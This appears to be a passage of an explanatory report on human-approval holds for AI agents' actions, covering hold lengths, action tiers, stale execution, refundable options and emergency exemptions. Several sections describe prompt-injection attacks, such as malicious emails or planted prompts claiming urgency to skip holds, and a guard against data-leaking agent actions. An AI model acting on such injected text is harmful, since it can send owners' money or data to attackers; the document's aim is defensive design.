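| Loss from a wrong action | Cost of waiting per minute | Best hold | Share of mistakes caught | Average gain per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
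| $500 | $0.02 | 43 minutes | 62% | $2.23 |
| $20,000 | $0.02 | 117 minutes | 70% | $137 |
| $500 | $0.50 | None | 0% | $0 |

Doubling the loss adds only 14 minutes to the best hold, so a loss 40 times as large makes the best hold less than three times as long. The exact length also matters little. In the first row, a hold of either 30 minutes or an hour achieves about 95% of the possible gain. An owner who can only guess at p and L can therefore choose a reasonable hold.

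Software engineers face the same problem when they decide how long to test a program before releasing it. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates a rule by Goel and Okumoto in which testing finds faults along the same kind of curve. The best testing time has the same form as w*, including the case where the answer is zero. It also has a cap, since testing is no use once the program is no longer in use. A hold needs a cap too, because an acceptance is no use after the offer has expired.

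In *Discrete Optimal Testing/Maintenance Policy in a Software Development Project*, Rinsaka and Dohi add a maintenance team that can fix faults fairly cheaply for a limited time after release. In one of their models, the best testing time fell from 122 weeks to 93 as users ran into faults faster, presumably because more faults surfaced while the team was still available. A good recall similarly shortens the best hold. If a later correction would recover half of the $500, the best hold falls from 43 minutes to about 30.

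The value of τ is a guess. A τ of about 10 minutes roughly reproduces the hospital figures for wrong drug frequencies, but those clinicians had placed the orders themselves, so an agent's owner will probably be slower to notice a mistake. With a τ of an hour, the best hold for the $500 action rises to 64 minutes. With a τ of three hours, it drops to zero, because the owner notices too few mistakes per minute to justify waiting. A louder alert would help a slow owner more than a longer hold would.

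### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the owner might notice a mistake from the first minute. If the agent acts at 23:00 and the owner sleeps until 07:00, the owner can't catch anything during the first eight hours of a hold, which cost $9.60. No hold on the $500 action can save more than $3.50 on average, so the agent should ask the owner before bedtime or act without a hold. For the $20,000 action, a hold until about 09:00 is still well worth the cost. Delay may also cost less than $0.02 a minute overnight, since the client is probably asleep too.

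No hold catches the other 30% of mistakes, which become visible only when the action takes effect.

Attackers can choose the hour and make a malicious email look ordinary. If the owner would recognise only one in ten such emails as wrong, a is 0.1, and with the other numbers in the first row unchanged, the best hold falls to about four minutes. The formula gives a shorter hold for a more dangerous kind of email because looking at it for longer wouldn't help the owner recognise it. Those emails need a check that produces new information, such as a phone call to the person who supposedly sent the invoice.

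### Tiers for an agent's actions

Nobody will run this calculation for every email, but a few round numbers can cover most of what the furniture supplier's agent does.

| Action | Hold | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Email to an existing client | 10 minutes | Send it |
| Purchase with free cancellation | None | Buy at once and tell the owner the cancellation deadline |
| Other purchase of up to $500 | 45 minutes | Buy |
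| Transfer of up to $5,000 to a familiar payee, matching an approved invoice | 45 minutes | Pay |
| Change to a forwarding rule, saved bank details or the address for alerts | 1 day, even if someone approves sooner | Drop it |

The email hold is shorter because clients often expect a quick reply. If waiting costs $0.10 a minute instead of $0.02, the best hold for a $500 loss is 11 minutes. The $5,000 transfer gets the same hold as the $500 purchase if it matches an invoice and is therefore only a tenth as likely as the purchase to be wrong. Approval doesn't shorten the day's wait on account changes, because an intruder might have given it.

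These holds should be longer when the recipient is new, the amount is unusual, or the agent has just read text from an untrusted source. If one of these conditions raises p from 1% to 5%, the best hold for a $500 loss rises from 43 minutes to 76.

A trigger can also change which default is better. If a lapse costs $10, as in the overnight payments, then by the same comparison it is better to let an unseen $500 action through when p is 1%, but to drop it when p is 5%. After a trigger, the software should therefore drop the action unless the owner approves it. The owner can release the action at any time, so the request can stay open for a day without delaying an owner who answers quickly.

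The trigger for untrusted text needs a narrow definition, because an agent that answers email reads outsiders' text all day. The trigger could apply when the recipient, amount or bank details in the action come from that text and do not appear in the supplier's own records.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a broader version. Once an agent has read data, their guard requires approval before any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. The guard would have stopped for approval at all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 for a cruder rule based on whether an action reads or writes. All 11 additional stops came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The guard paused for approval 1,904 times over 1,209 harmless runs, nine more than the cruder rule. But both rules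 produced about three requests for every two harmless runs, and the replay couldn't measure how carefully a person would answer that many.

### How published tiers compare

Waghmare and Sufi also suggest a policy for each of their five classes of action. The agent acts freely if an action has no outside effect. If it can restore the earlier state exactly, it acts and then notifies the owner. If it can only compensate for the effects, it asks first or stays within an approved budget. It asks every time about actions that are hard to recover from, and never takes irreversible ones, such as emailing outsiders, without explicit permission.

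Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and sets stricter approval requirements for payments, deletions and external messages. It also takes account of signals such as the time of day and recent anomalies. Fixed rules should determine the final risk level, because an attacker's text could lead a language model to rate a dangerous request as harmless.

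Both schemes treat ordinary email more strictly than the table does. They would catch more mistakes, but a supplier whose agent sends 60 emails a day would have to approve all 60. AWS itself warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamping. Shi and DiFranzo argue for more evidence and independent review when an action is harder to repair, which supports holding a transfer for longer than a refundable purchase.

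None of these schemes gives a length for a hold. AWS tells developers to set a time limit, pass unanswered requests to a second reviewer and normally block the action if nobody responds. The second reviewer would be worth adding to the table, because a colleague may be awake when the owner isn't.

### Tasks that a delay defeats

The formula treats every minute as equally expensive. Many urgent tasks instead have a deadline, and waiting costs nothing until the deadline passes.

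Suppose a timber merchant's quote expires at 17:00. A 45-minute hold does no harm if the agent decides at 15:00 to accept, but if it decides at 16:30, the hold ends after the quote has expired and the deal is lost. The software should compare the hold with the time left and, when the hold is too long, ask the owner for an immediate decision.

Choosing a hold for a scarce ticket is harder because nobody knows when the last one will sell. Suppose a concert ticket costs $200 and is worth $300 to the owner, and there is a 5% chance each minute that the concert sells out. The owner would lose $100 of value by missing out, so waiting costs about $5 a minute at first. If one purchase in 100 is wrong and someone would eventually notice 70% of the mistakes, a hold can save at most $1.40 per purchase on average, which is less than the roughly $2.50 cost of waiting thirty seconds.

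A hold usually reduces risk, but it can make a cancellation miss its deadline. If a hotel allows free cancellation until 18:00 and the agent tries to cancel at 17:50, a fifteen-minute hold means the agent's owner has to pay for the room. Sending the cancellation at once isn't entirely safe either, since agents sometimes cancel the wrong reservation. It is better for the agent to ask its owner that morning whether to cancel.

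If an agent is negotiating live with a merchant to buy oak, and each of its ten counteroffers is held for ten minutes, the holds add up to 100 minutes. The merchant can sell the oak to someone else in that time.

There seems to be little published data on how much a minute's delay matters in ticket sales or negotiations, but there is some for computer intrusions. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to others. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the theft of data began within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells fast responses to such attacks, so it has an interest in publishing alarming figures, but the figures would have to be very wrong for a 45-minute hold to make sense. An agent that waited that long before disconnecting an infected laptop would usually be too late.

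Faulty software can cost even more. Knight Capital's router traded more than 397 million shares, according to the SEC, and lost about $10 million a minute. A ten-minute hold on the order to disconnect it would have cost about $100 million. Compound's nine-day wait for a repair cost about $4,600 a minute in wrongly claimed rewards.

### Waits that add up

Holds add up when each message depends on the reply to the one before, so a ten-minute hold that seems harmless for one email can delay a long task by hours. Suppose the supplier's agent has to send 40 such messages to arrange a delivery. The holds alone take 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the agent starts at 9:00, the last message leaves at 15:40 even if everybody replies instantly.

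If the messages don't depend on each other, the agent can queue all 40 at once, so the total wait is ten minutes and the owner can check them in one sitting. Developers should measure the delay to a whole task, because an owner who loses most of a working day to holds will probably switch them off.

### Actions that go stale

A hold can also turn a correct action into a mistake, a problem called stale execution. At 9:00 an agent writes to a client that the last 20 oak chairs are in stock. The email waits in the outbox until 9:45, but a customer in the showroom buys the chairs at 9:30, so the email is false by the time the software releases it.

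The risk that an email becomes wrong while it is held can easily outweigh the benefit of the hold. Suppose the email depends on stock that changes at random, on average once every ten hours. There is a 7% chance that it becomes wrong during a 43-minute hold. If only 1% of emails were wrong to begin with, the same hold catches a mistake in just 0.6% of all emails. Without another check at release, the hold would create over ten times as many mistakes as it caught.

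*RASSG* (2026) discusses stale calls in software that starts a tool call while the user is still speaking. If the user corrects a date and the software doesn't cancel the first call in time, that call counts as stale even if a later call uses the right date. A held action can go wrong in the same way if the agent queues a corrected version without removing the old one.

Security researchers call the underlying problem "time of check to time of use". In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks for agents. In 56 of them, an agent read something and later acted as if it couldn't have changed. Browser agents have the same problem because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes later work that found it across ten open-source browser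 agents.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three remedies with GPT-4o, now an old model. Rewriting the user's request barely helped, reducing the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found only 14% of the agent's vulnerable plans. Combining the check and the action into a single tool worked much better, cutting the average gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

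A ten-minute hold makes that gap about 350 times longer than the original 1.7 seconds. The remedy still applies if the software checks again when it releases the action. With each held action, it should store the facts the action depends on, such as the stock level, the quoted price and the unpaid status of the invoice. When the hold ends, it should look them up again. If any of them has changed, or the client has written again, the software should return the action to the agent with the reason. Otherwise, it should act immediately.

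The owner's approval can also become outdated. Approving a purchase at $400 in the morning doesn't mean approving it at $480 in the afternoon, so a price change should require a new approval.

### Hold only the step that commits

In the delivery example, the first 39 of the 40 messages might be questions about dates and prices, and the last might be an order. If the software holds only the order for 45 minutes, it delays the task by 45 minutes instead of 400.

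*Parallax* (2026), a design for agent safeguards, makes a similar division. The system saves a copy of a file or database before the agent changes it, so the owner can undo the change. A saved copy can't bring back an email, so the design calls for human approval before irreversible actions on outside systems.

The owner can also reject the held order without wasting the earlier work. Zhai and colleagues tested agents whose users changed their minds partway through a task. Returning to the earliest step that conflicted with the new instructions worked about as well as starting over, and threw away about a fifteenth as many completed steps. If the owner wants a different carrier, for example, the agent can keep the answers about the client's opening hours.

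This approach also suits a negotiation, where the agent can make offers "subject to our written confirmation" while the software holds only the confirmation. It doesn't help with the scarce ticket, because the step that commits is also the urgent one. It also fails if the agent's questions reveal something confidential, for example if a carrier can work out from them which client is about to move offices.

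### Take a refundable option first

US airline passengers have a form of delay that doesn't slow them down. As of 9 July 2026, the federal rule in eCFR's *Customer Service Plan* required airlines to let people hold a reservation at the quoted fare without paying, or cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours if they booked a week or more before departure.

Suppose an agent books a $400 flight at noon on Monday for a trip three weeks later. The owner gets the seat and the fare immediately, and can still cancel for free until noon on Tuesday. Holding the booking for 24 hours before sending it would give the owner just as long to notice a wrong date, but the fare might rise or the flight fill up in the meantime.

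The US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-hour reservation requirement* explains that airlines can choose whether to hold a reservation without payment or sell a ticket that the customer can cancel. If the owner doesn't answer, an unpaid reservation lapses (default-cancel), while a purchased ticket stands (default-proceed). *American to Drop 24-hour Free Hold on Trip Reservations* (Matthews, 2016) reports that American Airlines switched from holds to cancellable tickets in 2016, so an owner who sees the alert two days late has paid for the ticket.

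The 24-hour rule may change. In July 2026 the department proposed relaxing its rule on how airlines advertise fares and extended a policy of not enforcing refund requirements for some renumbered flights. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) doesn't list the 24-hour rule among the changes, but the department is preparing further changes to its refund rules. The rule applies to airlines, so an agent that books through a travel website should check the site's terms.

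An agent can look for similar terms elsewhere, such as a hotel room with free cancellation, where the extra price is the cost of the delay. If the refundable room costs $15 more and one booking in 100 is wrong, paying extra makes sense only when a wrong booking would lose more than $1,500, even if the owner catches every mistake. A free option like the airline rule is much better value. Either way, the agent should never hold the cancellation past the deadline.

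### Approve limits in advance

The owner can also decide in advance. An instruction such as "Buy two tickets for Friday at up to $150 each" lets the agent buy as soon as sales open. In a negotiation, the owner can approve any price for the oak up to a set amount per tonne.

AWS recommends tying each advance approval to a specific operation or resource and making it easy to revoke. It advises against blanket approvals, such as permission for all future payments, and recommends that high-risk actions be excluded from advance approval or reconfirmed at intervals. A spending limit should cover the total as well as each purchase. An agent limited only to $150 per purchase can spend $6,000 in 40 purchases.

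A limit reduces L, the loss from a wrong action, but not the chance that the action is wrong. The agent could still buy tickets for the wrong Friday. In a negotiation, the agent might also reveal the limit. If the merchant's agent gets it to admit that the owner would pay $900 a tonne, the price is unlikely to end up at $800. The payment software can enforce the limit without disclosing it to the agent, but the agent then has to bargain without knowing how high it can go.

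### Act now and review at once

For an intrusion, the agent may have to act before anyone can look. Suppose the action is fully reversible and a person reviews it within a few minutes. Let p be the chance that the alarm is false, k the cost per minute of acting on a false alarm, and h the cost per minute of ignoring a real one. Acting first is better when

(1 − p) × h > p × k

Suppose disconnecting a server costs $50 a minute in lost orders and an intruder does $500 of damage a minute. If 80% of alarms are false, waiting for the review loses an average of $100 a minute to intruders, while disconnecting loses an average of $40 a minute to false alarms, so the agent should disconnect the server. If 95% are false, those averages are $25 and $47.50, and the agent should wait.

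The review has to come quickly because an action becomes harder to undo as other people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file and then restored the saved original. When someone else had changed a different paragraph in the meantime, restoring the original erased that person's work in all four versions of the test. A tool that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the decision to a person.

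Attackers will try to use any exemption for emergencies. CrowdStrike says attackers planted malicious prompts in AI tools at more than 90 organisations, and they can easily use such a prompt to claim that a payment is urgent. The exemption should therefore depend on the type of action, not on the agent's account of the emergency. A security agent could be allowed to disconnect a laptop immediately but never to wipe it, and the supplier's agent should not be able to skip the hold on a new bank account because of a message about a deadline.
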